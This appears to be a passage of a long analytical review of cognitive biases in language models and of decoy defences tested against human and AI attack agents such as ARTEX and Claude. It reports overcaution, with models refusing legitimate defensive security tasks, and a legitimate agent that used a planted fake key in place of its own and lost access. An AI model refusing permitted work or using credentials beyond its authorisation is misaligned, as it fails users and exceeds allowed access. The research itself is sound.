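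The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. In that family, the share fell to 38.9 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 30.6 per cent at 32 billion, and was the same at 72 billion. *MindScope* (2024) likewise found less of most biases in the larger of two Llama 2 models. Knipper and colleagues also give a figure of 39.5 per cent for the benefit of size, but it is hard to interpret because they describe it in the abstract as the share of cases in which size can help and in the conclusion as the largest reduction in bias.

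More detailed prompts reduced the average share of biased answers from 39.0 to 34.5 per cent. For availability bias, in which a vivid example distorts an estimate of risk, the share fell from 27.8 to 12.9 per cent. But it rose for overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character instead of circumstances. At the third level of detail, that share increased by 14.4 points, from 33.3 to 47.7 per cent, although the abstract gives a maximum increase of 8.8 points.

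Knipper and colleagues don't describe a control version of their questions, so the percentages are hard to judge. A model that guessed between one biased and one unbiased option would give biased answers half the time. The standard for bias is also doubtful in some items. In one, a model had to say who was more likely to be a photographer: Benjamin, who had tattoos and wore a baggy designer shirt, or James, who was formally dressed. The model chose Benjamin, which the researchers marked as biased because they counted "either" as the correct answer.

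But clothes can be evidence of a person's job. Suppose one of the two men is a photographer, and each is equally likely to be the one before we consider their clothes. If photographers dress like Benjamin twice as often as other people do, and like James half as often, Bayes' rule gives odds of four to one that the photographer is Benjamin. This item tests for representativeness, the bias that models showed most often, and some of the answers counted as biased may have been reasonable.

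Models that reason at length before answering gave fewer biased answers. Of two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model gave biased answers to 18.2 per cent of the framing questions and the ordinary one to 39.8 per cent. A typical framing question compares a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate to one with an 83 per cent success rate, so one subtraction shows which is better. For representativeness, the reasoning model's rate was also lower, at 41.3 per cent compared with 59.9 per cent, although Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped this much only with framing.

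GPT-4.1 did well without reasoning at length, almost tying with o4-mini at 17.9 per cent. Newer models have replaced all of these. In the 2026 nudge experiments with screen-operating agents, more reasoning made them less susceptible to some cues and more to others.

### Did models get their biases from human text?

The usual explanation is that models inherit human biases. People's writing contains biased judgements, and a model learns to reproduce them when it learns to continue that writing. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers, many of which people wrote or selected. However, human writing also includes statistics textbooks, sound advice and corrections of other people's mistakes, and this argument doesn't explain why a model would reproduce the errors and not the corrections.

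In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage of training affects a model's biases more. They started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction set and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the battery by Malberg and colleagues.

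If fine-tuning were the main source of bias, models with the same instructions should have had similar scores. Instead, the scores depended more on pretraining:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning instructions | 1.235 | 1.282 |

The groups overlap a good deal. On a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, which was statistically significant, and grouping by instructions scored 0.028, which was not. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned.

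This is good evidence that something about the pretrained model shapes its later biases, but it doesn't show that human bias in the text is responsible. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, and the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the text.

Results on belief bias complicate the argument that models inherit their biases from human text. People tend to accept an argument more readily when they believe its conclusion, though belief doesn't affect whether the argument is valid. On valid arguments, the pretrained T5 and OLMo models both scored close to zero for this bias. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50, in the human direction, and OLMo scored −0.32, in the opposite direction. Inheritance alone can't explain this difference, because both models had learned from large amounts of human text. The bias also appeared only after fine-tuning,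 though pretraining may have helped determine its direction.

When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the original fine-tuning with a cheaper method and averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated at only 0.49 with the original OLMo's and 0.59 with the original T5's. A bias profile based on a single training run may therefore also be partly due to chance.

Other errors come from the task of predicting text. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. People's fondness for round numbers may explain why 30 is more common, so the model's error may stem indirectly from a human preference. But a person who counts the letters one by one has no reason to find 29 harder.

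Models also don't seem to learn everything about how people choose. According to Ku and colleagues, when LLMs predicted how people would choose between gambles, the predicted choices were far more rational than the ones people actually make.

### Looking for biases inside a model

To show a shared cause, researchers have to examine how answers are produced as well as the answers themselves. Huang and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that classify a prompt from a model's internal activity as the model processes it, on versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters. Their first probes were more than 99 per cent accurate even at the earliest layer, where the model has done almost no processing. The researchers had added an instruction to think carefully to one of the two sets of prompts, and they realised that the probes were only detecting this instruction.

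They then gave both sets similar advice. One version said a rule of thumb was reliable, and the other said it wasn't. The new probes were right 97.8 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models represent biases internally. But the two versions still differed in wording, so the probes may have detected what the advice said rather than whether the model would follow it. A stricter test would keep the wording constant and check whether a probe can predict which questions the model will answer with a bias.

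A probe trained on one model was 49.7 per cent accurate on the other, no better than guessing. This doesn't prove that the two models work differently, because they could store the same information in different formats.

Ku and colleagues point out that a pattern found inside a model may not affect its behaviour, and that researchers have to change the pattern to find out. Huang and colleagues did so by subtracting the pattern they associated with a bias while the model was running, which reduced the bias by 26 to 32 per cent. However, subtracting a random pattern also reduced it, and the patterns associated with biases did only 1.6 per cent better. Subtracting the patterns for Qwen's judgement biases also lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 19 points. Much of the reduction in bias may therefore come from disturbing the model in general.

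Even a clean result would have shown only what causes the bias in a model, not whether the bias has the same cause in people. Huang and colleagues believe that the mechanisms in LLMs differ fundamentally from those in people.

### Does reading in order make bias unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, propose that people and LLMs could share biases because both take in information in sequence, even if LLMs did not inherit them from people. They claim to prove that LLMs that write one word after another must favour early information and be influenced by anchors.

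In these models, each word divides its attention between itself and the words before it, in shares that add up to 1. Wu and colleagues add up the attention that each position receives and argue that earlier positions always receive more. This is true if every word divides its attention equally, but not in general. Suppose that in a text of three words, the second gives 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to itself, while the third gives 0.1 to the first, 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to itself. The first word gives all its attention to itself, so it receives 1.2 in total, while the second receives 1.7.

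| | Received by word 1 | Received by word 2 | Received by word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Unequal attention | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The proof works only if later words attend equally to the two positions being compared, an assumption the paper doesn't list. When attention is unequal, the second word receives the most.

The paper's theorem has three assumptions: attention is never negative, and at least one word gives some attention to an earlier one; no word can use later words; and the model's output depends on both the content and the position of words. The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion that changing the order of the words sometimes changes the output. This conclusion doesn't show that early information has an advantage. It also holds for a model that always favours the last item on a list, and for any competent reader, since "dog bites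 man" and "man bites dog" have different meanings.

The theorem about anchoring has a similar gap. Wu and colleagues argue that an anchor must affect the answer because the model pays attention to it. But a model could attend to the anchor and still answer "50" every time. They also estimate that a typical model's answer carries at least 3.2 nats (a unit of information) about the anchor. They describe this estimate as rough, but it is impossible in their own experiment, which used two anchor values for each question. An anchor with two possible values contains at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

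According to a third theorem, removing the effect of order exactly would take too much computation. Averaging a model's answers over every order of eight items does require 40,320 runs. However, software could sort the items alphabetically before they reach the model, and a single run would then give the same answer whatever the original order. The model might still favour items near the start of the alphabet. Wu and colleagues accept that averaging over a random sample of orders gives a good approximation with much less computation.

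The researchers' experiments are more informative than their proofs. They asked 12 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, to estimate quantities after reading eight sentences, one of which contained an anchor. A curve in which anchoring weakens the later the anchor appears accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. The 289 people they tested were also more strongly anchored when the anchor came before the background information than after it. Moving the anchor had a similar effect on models and people, which supports a shared response.

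The numerical link between the AI and human effects is weak. Wu and colleagues predicted an effect in people of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and they report 0.52. But their published means differ by 0.17, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, which implies an effect of about 0.79. The prediction also depends little on the models. The part of the formula based on them comes to about 0.05, so to produce the predicted range, it has to be multiplied by a constant of 7 to 11, which the researchers calibrated on earlier studies of people.

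A better test would compare models that read in order with models that don't, such as T5, which reads the whole question at once before it writes an answer. If moving the anchor affected T5 as much as it affects models that read in order, reading in order could not be the only cause of the effect.

### Famous questions, small rewordings and real actions

Many classic bias questions appear in textbooks and on websites, often with both the right answer and the usual human mistake. A model that saw a question in training may repeat either one. This contamination can make the model look more rational or more humanlike than it is.

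Malberg and colleagues used new scenarios, such as one about an invented marketing manager, so the biases they found are unlikely to be just memorised answers, although a model might still recognise the form of a test. Their questions have also been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them, even though the researchers asked developers not to do this. Wu and colleagues adapted their anchoring questions from a well-known 1995 study, so contamination is more likely there. Researchers could estimate its effect by giving a model both a famous question and a new one with the same structure.

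Critics can also point out that small changes in wording can weaken or strengthen a bias. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) tested two prompting methods against six biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One method reduced the biases and the other had little effect. Huang and colleagues told models to rely on objective facts and measured how often their answers matched those they gave without a bias trigger. With this instruction, the matches rose from 16.5 to 24.2 per cent in tests of the illusion of control, but fell from 42.8 to 21.8 per cent in tests of hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

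Sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself make models unlike people, because people also change their choices when the wording changes, which is known as the framing effect. A comparison would have to test whether the same rewordings have the same effects on both, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Knipper and colleagues tested people. For the narrower claim that models make the same errors as people, an average over many wordings is more reliable than the result of any single question.

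Nearly all these tests record a model's answers to questions, which can differ from its actions. The Gemma models in the bandit experiments often reasoned correctly in writing but then chose the greedy option. A model could likewise resist an anchor in a questionnaire and follow one while it works. CyBiasBench records actions, but it lacks control and treated versions of its sessions that could link a preference to a particular human bias.

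The same method would work for actions. Suppose an agent has to look for errors in a large collection of files and decides for itself how many to check. In its instructions, the experimenter gives it a reference number, either 20 or 80, and tells it that a computer drew the number at random. If the agent checks 31 files on average with the low number and 40 with the high one, its anchoring index is 9/60, or 0.15. The experimenter could then ask the same model how many files it would check, and compare the index for its answers with the index for its actions. Having people do both versions would show whether they and the model make the same error when they act as well as when they answer.

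## Human and AI attackers facing the same decoys

Researchers have spent several years designing networks that exploit the biases of human attackers. People and AI agents can attack the same network, which makes it a practical way to compare them. If an agent makes different mistakes from a person, a defence based on human psychology may not work against it.

### Using biases as a defence

In 2023, IARPA started a programme called ReSCIND, short for "Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses". IARPA's *ReSCIND* page describes two kinds of tool, triggers and sensors. A trigger is something placed in a network to bring out a particular bias in an attacker, such as a file that tempts them to keep working on a hopeless target. A sensor estimates from ordinary network records whether the attacker has the bias. The programme aims to make attackers waste time and effort,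 which also gives defenders more time to notice them.

The programme grew out of experiments with decoys. In the Tularosa study, 138 professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them, took part in a two-day exercise. *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers' Network Exploitation Activities* (Aggarwal, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2024) reports that deception frustrated and confused the participants, and that later analyses found signs of anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* (2023) adds that decoys in such experiments often slowed attackers and set off alerts.

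In another study, Moonraker, attackers tended to choose the first or last address in a list of machines. If nothing distinguishes the machines, this habit doesn't hurt the attackers unless a defender puts a decoy at the top of the list.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran their own study with six people. When choosing between two tools for copying stolen files, participants picked the one they had used earlier about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers counted this as recency bias, but that tool was also the stealthier of the two, so a careful attacker would have picked it anyway.

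### The GAMBiT experiments

In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested triggers on 61 people in three rounds. After passing a skills test, participants spent two days trying to break into a simulated small-business network and steal data.

| Round | Dates | Participants | Triggers in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | July–September 2024 | 19 | Yes |
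| Second | November–December 2024 | 20 | No |
| Third | February–March 2025 | 22 | Yes |

The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed the only complete route to the most protected data. The next table lists the five triggers that participants encountered most often. Each percentage is a share of the people who encountered that trigger.

| Trigger | Intended bias | Encountered it | Interacted with it |
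|---|---|---|---|
| Password-protected decoy | Sunk cost (continuing because of past effort) | 18 | 56% |
| Note offering a quick way in | Loss aversion (weighing losses more than gains) | 17 | 71% |
| Commands that did not work as expected | Confirmation bias and sunk cost | 14 | 57% |
| Fake administrator accounts | Base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) | 13 | 69% |
| Eye-catching file names | Availability | 10 | 60% |

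The fake accounts had names and group memberships that suggested special privileges, but the researchers had removed those privileges. The note, which seemed to come from an earlier attacker, mentioned login details that might work at once and a slower but more reliable attack. Beltz and colleagues counted immediate use of the login details as biased, reasoning that the slower attack would feel like a loss of time. However, it can be reasonable to try something unlikely to work first if it takes little enough effort, so the choice alone doesn't show loss aversion.

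The researchers measured progress by the deepest part of the network each person reached, on a scale from 1 to 12. The median was higher in the group without triggers than in either group with them (p = 0.0495). This is weak evidence, because the p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and most participants never got past the second step.

The evidence that the triggers diverted people is stronger. In the second round, without triggers, participants sent an average of 67.8 per cent of their commands to the 13 machines on the route. In the third round, with triggers, the average was 49.5 per cent (p = 0.003), a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. One sentence in the paper reverses the two groups, but the published averages and the rest of the analysis both show the lower share in the third round. Participants in the third round also set off more security alerts on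 one of the early machines (p = 0.038).

The three groups attacked at different times, so something other than the triggers may have changed between rounds. Beltz and colleagues also improved the set-up after the first round. They recruited the second and third groups together, which makes those two easier to compare. Running both versions of the network during the same weeks and randomly assigning people to them would have removed most of this doubt.

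Even if the triggers caused the difference, they may not have worked through biases. The network in the second round had no fake items, so attackers had less to investigate. A better control would contain equally believable decoys that did not appeal to any bias. The results for individual triggers also do little to support the psychological explanation. The fake administrator accounts produced no significant change in how often people used administrator accounts, or in how soon they first tried to gain higher privileges.

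The sensor results are also inconclusive. The score for base-rate neglect rises when an attacker repeats an action that has just worked or drops one that has just failed. The score for confirmation bias rises when an attacker repeats an action that has worked less often than expected. So an attacker whose attempts keep failing can raise its base-rate neglect score by stopping or its confirmation bias score by continuing. The program also scales its five bias scores to add up to 1, so it cannot classify an attacker as unbiased. The figures for progress and commands don't depend on these scores.

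Other ReSCIND researchers have had similar trouble inferring a bias from behaviour. In *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025) counted how often 17 hackers secured their continued access to a system, and treated this as a sign of loss aversion. Hackers who described themselves as more willing to take risks did this less often, but the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.43, p = 0.065). Any attacker who might lose access benefits from a second way in, whether or not they are loss-averse.

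### A design that controls for the person

Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, gave each hacker two similar challenges, one with a trigger and one without, to avoid differences between groups. Half the hackers received the trigger in the first challenge and half in the second. Each challenge was a website with two pages to attack, only one of which was vulnerable. The trigger was a log that mentioned the safe page far more often than the vulnerable one.

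The researchers expected the log to make more people start with the safe page. At two hacking events, with about 58 and 16 participants, they found no significant effect on the first choice in either challenge.

Time spent on pages did differ, but only in the second challenge. At the smaller event, people who saw the trigger spent 31 seconds per visit on safe pages, compared with 9.5 seconds for people who did not (p = 0.016). At the larger event, people who saw it spent 5.7 seconds on vulnerable pages, compared with 17.2 seconds for those who did not (p = 0.008).

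The first of these results is less certain than it looks. The published test statistic and p-value fit about 50 observations, but only 16 people took part. The analysis therefore seems to have treated repeated visits by the same person as independent observations, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

### A wrong belief can lead to the right action

The fake administrator accounts raise the question, also relevant to AI agents, of what an attacker who neglects base rates would do. Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts, of which 5 per cent are privileged. An "admin" label appears on 80 per cent of the privileged accounts and 10 per cent of the others.

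| | Labelled "admin" | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not privileged | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The probability that a labelled account is privileged is 40/135, or about 0.30. Someone who neglects the base rate might wrongly say 0.80, because 80 per cent of privileged accounts have the label. But only 10 of the 865 unlabelled accounts are privileged, or about 1 per cent, so an attacker looking for privileges should check the labelled accounts first, and would do so with either estimate.

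As with the credential that might have been a trap, a wrong estimate changes what the attacker does only for some sizes of loss. Suppose a privileged account is worth 10 to the attacker, a failed attempt loses 10, and the attacker can't safely check an account before trying to use it. The person whose estimate is 0.80 will try a labelled account and lose about 4 on average, while the other will leave it alone.

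An experimenter therefore needs one test for the belief and another for the action. To test the belief, they can ask for the probability in two networks that use labels the same way but have different shares of privileged accounts. If the share rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the correct answer rises from 0.30 to 0.89. Someone who gives the same answer for both networks is neglecting the base rate, like the people who judged the engineers and lawyers.

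The experimenter can test the action by telling the attacker that the probability is 0.30 and varying the penalty for a failed attempt. An attacker who still tries the account when the penalty is 10 is choosing badly for some reason other than a wrong estimate.

### Human testers and an AI agent

GrammaTech, a security company that took part in ReSCIND, gave human testers and an AI agent the same simulated attack tasks and looked for 13 biases, including anchoring, sunk cost and the default effect. In *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM*, Inoue and Fry (2026) report that the agent "appeared much more susceptible to base rate neglect" than the people.

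The public abstract of their poster gives no effect sizes. GrammaTech's *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers*, a longer account for general readers, explains that the agent relied on immediate signals and ignored background probabilities. Neither text states how many people took part, which model the agent used or how the researchers measured its neglect of those probabilities. If they counted every case where the agent tried a labelled account first as neglect, they may have marked a sensible action as a mistake. Agents also differ in how they attack, so a result for one doesn't show how all of them behave.

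The study's most useful finding may be about the experiment itself. One test was for the "hot stove" effect, in which a bad experience makes someone avoid an option afterwards. When a human tester took a certain action, a sharply worded warning popped up, which could make them change course. The agent read the page's entire source, including the warning, as soon as the page loaded, so it saw the warning before it had done anything to be punished for.

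A second test recorded whether testers opened parts of a page that were hidden at first. A person who opened one showed some interest in it. The agent read the hidden parts along with everything else, so the test could not measure what interested the agent.

These failures do not show that the agent lacked the biases, because it did not have the experience that the researchers meant to test, even though the page was the same. The researchers could have kept the warning on the server and sent it only after the action, so that people and the agent received it at the same point. *AgentLSD* (2026), a framework for testing AI security agents with traps, checks that each trap reaches the agent through the intended channel. It also labels each trap by the failure it is meant to cause, separately from how it is delivered.

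### A good fake also deceives a rational attacker

The main objection to treating decoys as tests of bias is that an attacker can fall for one without reasoning badly. Suppose the defender in the earlier example adds 200 fake accounts labelled "admin". Only 40 of the 335 labelled accounts are now privileged, so the true probability that a labelled account is privileged falls to 0.12. An attacker who doesn't know about the fakes will still calculate 0.30, which is wrong even though the attacker hasn't ignored any available information.

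Beltz and colleagues accept part of this objection when they describe their sensor for availability bias. They note that real administrator accounts often have "admin" in their names, so it is rational to target accounts with such names. They argue that the information is still useful to a defender, which is true, but a defender can use a sensible habit as easily as a bias.

Which explanation is correct matters even to a defender who only wants to catch intruders, because it affects how long the defence will last. Beltz and colleagues claim that their triggers work below conscious awareness and are therefore harder to discover and avoid than ordinary decoys. If so, a trigger should keep much of its effect after attackers learn about it, just as an anchor can influence people who know that it is random. If the triggers instead work only because attackers lack information, learning that information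 should be enough to defeat the triggers.

Researchers could test this by telling some attackers how many fake accounts the network contains. In the example, these attackers should lower their estimate from 0.30 to 0.12 and stop trying accounts when the penalty for failure exceeds about 1.4. Attackers who carried on as before would be making a mistake that deception could not explain.

A general warning that a network may contain decoys is not enough for such a test. Attackers may respond by checking everything, which could slow them down even if it is reasonable. Hitaj and colleagues report that deception in studies such as Tularosa affected performance especially when attackers had been told it might be present. Either cognitive bias or reasonable checking could explain that result.

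The same objection applies to runs of success. Inoue and Fry give the example of an attacker who breaks into several independent systems in a row and wrongly expects the next to be easier. But machines in one organisation are often not independent, because the same people may have set them up the same way.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a group of machines shares a flaw. If it does, each attack succeeds with probability 0.9, and if it doesn't, each succeeds with probability 0.3. The first attack then has a 60 per cent chance of success. After three successes, the odds of a shared flaw have risen from 1:1 to 27:1, because each success multiplies them by 0.9/0.3. The next attack has a probability of

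(27/28) × 0.9 + (1/28) × 0.3 = 0.88.

The attacker is right to be more confident. Psychologists also overstated this supposed error in basketball, as the reanalysis of the hot hand showed. To find a real fallacy, researchers would have to use machines with unrelated weaknesses and make sure the attackers knew the weaknesses were unrelated.

### Decoys against AI attackers

Most studies of decoys and AI attackers compare a network that has decoys with one that has no extra protection. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, used three conditions to show how much the decoys themselves contribute. The target was a small practice service holding protected records. In the first condition, a page on the service leaked a working access key. In the second, Ghifiardi removed the page. In the third, the page offered a fake key, and using it cut off the attacker.

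An agent running on a model with 4 billion parameters attacked each version 20 times.

| Condition | Agent obtained the records | Defence cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Repairing the weakness therefore provided all of the protection, while the decoy detected the attacker. Without the middle condition, the decoy would have appeared to cause the whole drop from 20 to 0. With only 20 sessions per condition, the true attack success rate in either protected version could still be as high as about 16 per cent.

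The 19 agents that used the fake key had not obviously chosen badly, since they had no other key and a leaked one was worth trying. In an earlier exploratory test, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored fake files and pages because a real leak was available, and obtained the records in six requests. Both responses are what one would expect of a sensible attacker. Ghifiardi concludes that decoys must be on the attacker's path rather than beside it, although the earlier test had only one session in each set-up.

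*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger attackers. The paper's defence has an LLM read an application's source code and plan fake pages and credentials for it. When a visitor touches a decoy, or attacks a place where the LLM predicted an attack, the defence redirects all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | With the defence |
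|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | the same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using by August 2026, ran on a DeepSeek model in this study. Nine of its first 40 tasks had no valid run with the defence. The result for Claude is less general because the researchers designed the defence from observations of Claude on the same tasks.

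With the defence in place, ARTEX still broke into the copy in 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs, the defence identified the attacker when it attacked an expected place, and in the other 23 it did so through a fake page or another decoy. More than half of the detections therefore didn't require the attacker to believe anything false. Roh and colleagues did not test a defence that only blocked the attackers it had identified, so their results don't show how much the decoys and the copy add to ordinary detection.

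Two other systems, AgentTrap and AgentSnare, leave the real weakness within reach and rely on attackers preferring the bait. AgentTrap reduced attack success only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. AgentSnare had no reported real break-ins over three attempts at each of 15 tasks, so decoys can sometimes work even when a real path is open.

ARTEX's written reports provide better evidence of a mistake than its break-ins do. Including those against a second version of the defence, ARTEX had 110 valid runs against decoys and reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of them. Five of those 30 reports also described some other item as a decoy or trap. In one, ARTEX concluded that a password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file as real.

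A simple calculation shows why this looks wrong. Suppose one such file in ten is planted, the passwords in planted files never work, and those in genuine files fail 20 per cent of the time because they are out of date. After one failed login, the probability that the file is planted rises from 0.10 to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36.

An attacker that doubts the password should also doubt the key, especially if it has already concluded that the password is a decoy. Ignoring this evidence from the password would be a mistake in judgement, however good the fake is. But five reports are too few to establish a bias, and Roh and colleagues did not work out the order in which ARTEX found the items. Claude never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against decoys, although its instructions and the way the researchers recorded its answers were different.

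Some failures to spot decoys come from a lack of knowledge. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent recognised 97 per cent of decoy systems when its prompt described their typical signs, and 19 per cent when it did not.

Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation for one incident in Ghifiardi's study. A legitimate agent, which was not supposed to attack anything, had the correct access key in its instructions. It opened the page with the fake key, used that key instead of its own, and lost its access. It could have avoided this mistake without recognising the fake, because its own key worked. In another run, a legitimate agent on a different model saw the same bait and left it alone.

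## Separating bias from skill, instructions, training and software

Suppose an agent attacks databases more than anything else, whatever the application or prompt. The cause may be bias, but the agent may also lack the skill for other attacks, read its instructions differently from the researcher, have learned in training to favour or avoid certain actions, or run in a harness that makes some actions easier. Watching more sessions can't reveal the reason, because an agent's goals can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. A researcher has to change something and see whether the preference changes too.

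### Lack of skill

An agent that is good at only one kind of attack is right to use it, so its preference may reflect skill rather than bias. To test this, a researcher can tell the agent to try an attack it usually avoids, on a target where that attack works. If it succeeds about as often as it does with the attack it usually chooses, lack of skill doesn't explain the avoidance.

Lim and colleagues reported that GLM succeeded in 41 per cent of its attempts to make a server fetch an address, Claude in 13.5 per cent and Codex in none. All the agents attacked the same applications, so there were weaknesses that Codex didn't exploit, perhaps because it lacked skill or made too few attempts. Command injection almost never worked for any agent, so the cause could be either the agents or the applications.

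The steered sessions approximate the test because their prompts requested each family in turn. Across the 50 combinations of agent and family, those that worked best in the free-choice sessions also tended to work best on request (rank correlation +0.702). Part of this pattern must come from the applications, since some families are harder for every agent. Comparing agents on the same family and application would remove that part.

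### A different reading of the instructions

The CyBiasBench prompts give no scoring rule and tell the agent to stop when it judges the assessment "sufficiently complete". A researcher could test the agent with several explicit goals, such as achieving one working break-in, finding as many different flaws as possible, or checking every attack family. If the agent's choices change to suit each goal, its original preference may have come from how it interpreted the prompt. If it still favours database injection under every goal, its interpretation of the original prompt is unlikely to explain the preference.

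*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) put six models in the same harness and gave them 40 vulnerable web services to attack. An agent proved a break-in by submitting a flag, a secret string hidden in the service. Gemini 3 Pro submitted 13 flags, 11 of them correct, while DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted eight, all correct. If a correct flag earns one point and a wrong one subtracts c points, Gemini's score is 11 − 2c and DeepSeek's is 8. Gemini therefore scores higher only if c is less than 1.5.

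Whether DeepSeek was too cautious depends on the penalty for a wrong flag. An experimenter could state this penalty and vary it, to see whether the agent submits doubtful flags more often when the penalty is small. The difference between 11 and 8 correct flags out of 40 could also easily be due to chance.

### Training that rewarded or discouraged an action

Developers train models to refuse some requests, which can make an agent avoid an attack that would work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defence competition in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They reported that models refused legitimate defensive tasks when the wording resembled an attack request, and that the models refused even more often when the user said they had permission. Every CyBiasBench prompt describes the test as authorised, so that wording might have affected some agents more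 than others.

To test for trained caution, researchers can describe the same permitted action once in neutral words and once in alarming ones. If the agent avoids the action only when the words are alarming, training is a likely cause. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also compare versions from before and after safety training.

A preference learned in training can still be a bias. If a model favours database injection because its training text contained many examples of it, and keeps using it despite having evidence that another method works better, that preference is a bias. But a model that avoids an attack because its developer trained it to may be putting the developer's goal above the user's, without misjudging anything.

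The harness can also affect whether trained caution shows up in behaviour. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave several agents permission to test a university network. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built, used the same model in one configuration and had no refusals.

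### A harness that makes some actions easier

A harness can change an agent's choices even if the model has no preference. Pasquini and colleagues found that some harnesses partly hide some types of passwords and keys in command output before the model reads it, while others hide nothing. A model that sees only part of a stolen password may fail to log in and switch to other attacks. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a command run and where they cut long output, so a slow scan that finishes in one harness may fail in another.

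Separating a model's biases from the effects of its software requires running the same model in different harnesses. CyBiasBench doesn't allow that comparison, because each model ran in a different command-line program: Claude in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 Codex in Codex, Gemini in Gemini CLI, Kimi in Kimi CLI and GLM in OpenCode. The agents shared a set of security tools, but their harnesses could differ in instructions, memory and rules for running commands. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the agents' resistance to steering comes from training, prompting or the software environment.

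To see what is missing, suppose two models each run in two harnesses. The table gives invented figures for the share of their attempts that went to database injection.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 50% |

A researcher who tested only model 1 in harness X and model 2 in harness Y would find a 30-point difference and might attribute it to the models. The full table shows that the average difference is 10 points between models and 20 points between harnesses.

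A preference can also be stronger in one particular combination. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, measure this by subtracting the model's average and the harness's average from the combination's result, then adding the overall average. For model 1 in harness X, that gives

70 − 55 − 60 + 50 = 5 points.

Model 1 therefore uses database injection 5 points more often in harness X than the averages predict. Zhang and colleagues apply this formula to how often agents finish a task properly, but it works equally well for selection rates.

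### How much models and harnesses each contribute

Several studies from 2026 test combinations of models and harnesses, but they measure success, not which attacks the agents choose. The closest to CyBiasBench is *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), which tested three general coding harnesses on 104 web hacking challenges. With GPT-5 as the model, Codex solved 70 challenges on its first pass, Pi 58 and OpenCode 57. OpenCode and Pi stopped earlier on many of the challenges they failed. Early stopping could also explain some of the low entropy in CyBiasBench.

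Changing the model made a larger difference than changing the harness. Average solve rates differed by 25 percentage points across the three models and by about 12.5 across the three harnesses. In the Codex harness, GPT-5 solved 67.3 per cent of the challenges on average, GPT-5.2 79.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 92.3 per cent. The spending limit also changed between models, but GPT-5.5 still solved 89 of the 104 challenges for no more than GPT-5's limit of $0.75 each. The sizes of these differences depend on which models and harnesses the study included, and Codex may have had an advantage because OpenAI designed it for its own models.

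Two harnesses built for security testing also scored higher than plain Codex with the same model. MAPTA, which divides the work among several agents, scored 9.6 points higher, and a newer version of PentestGPT scored about 5.2 points higher. The study took both scores from other papers, so budgets and conditions may have differed.

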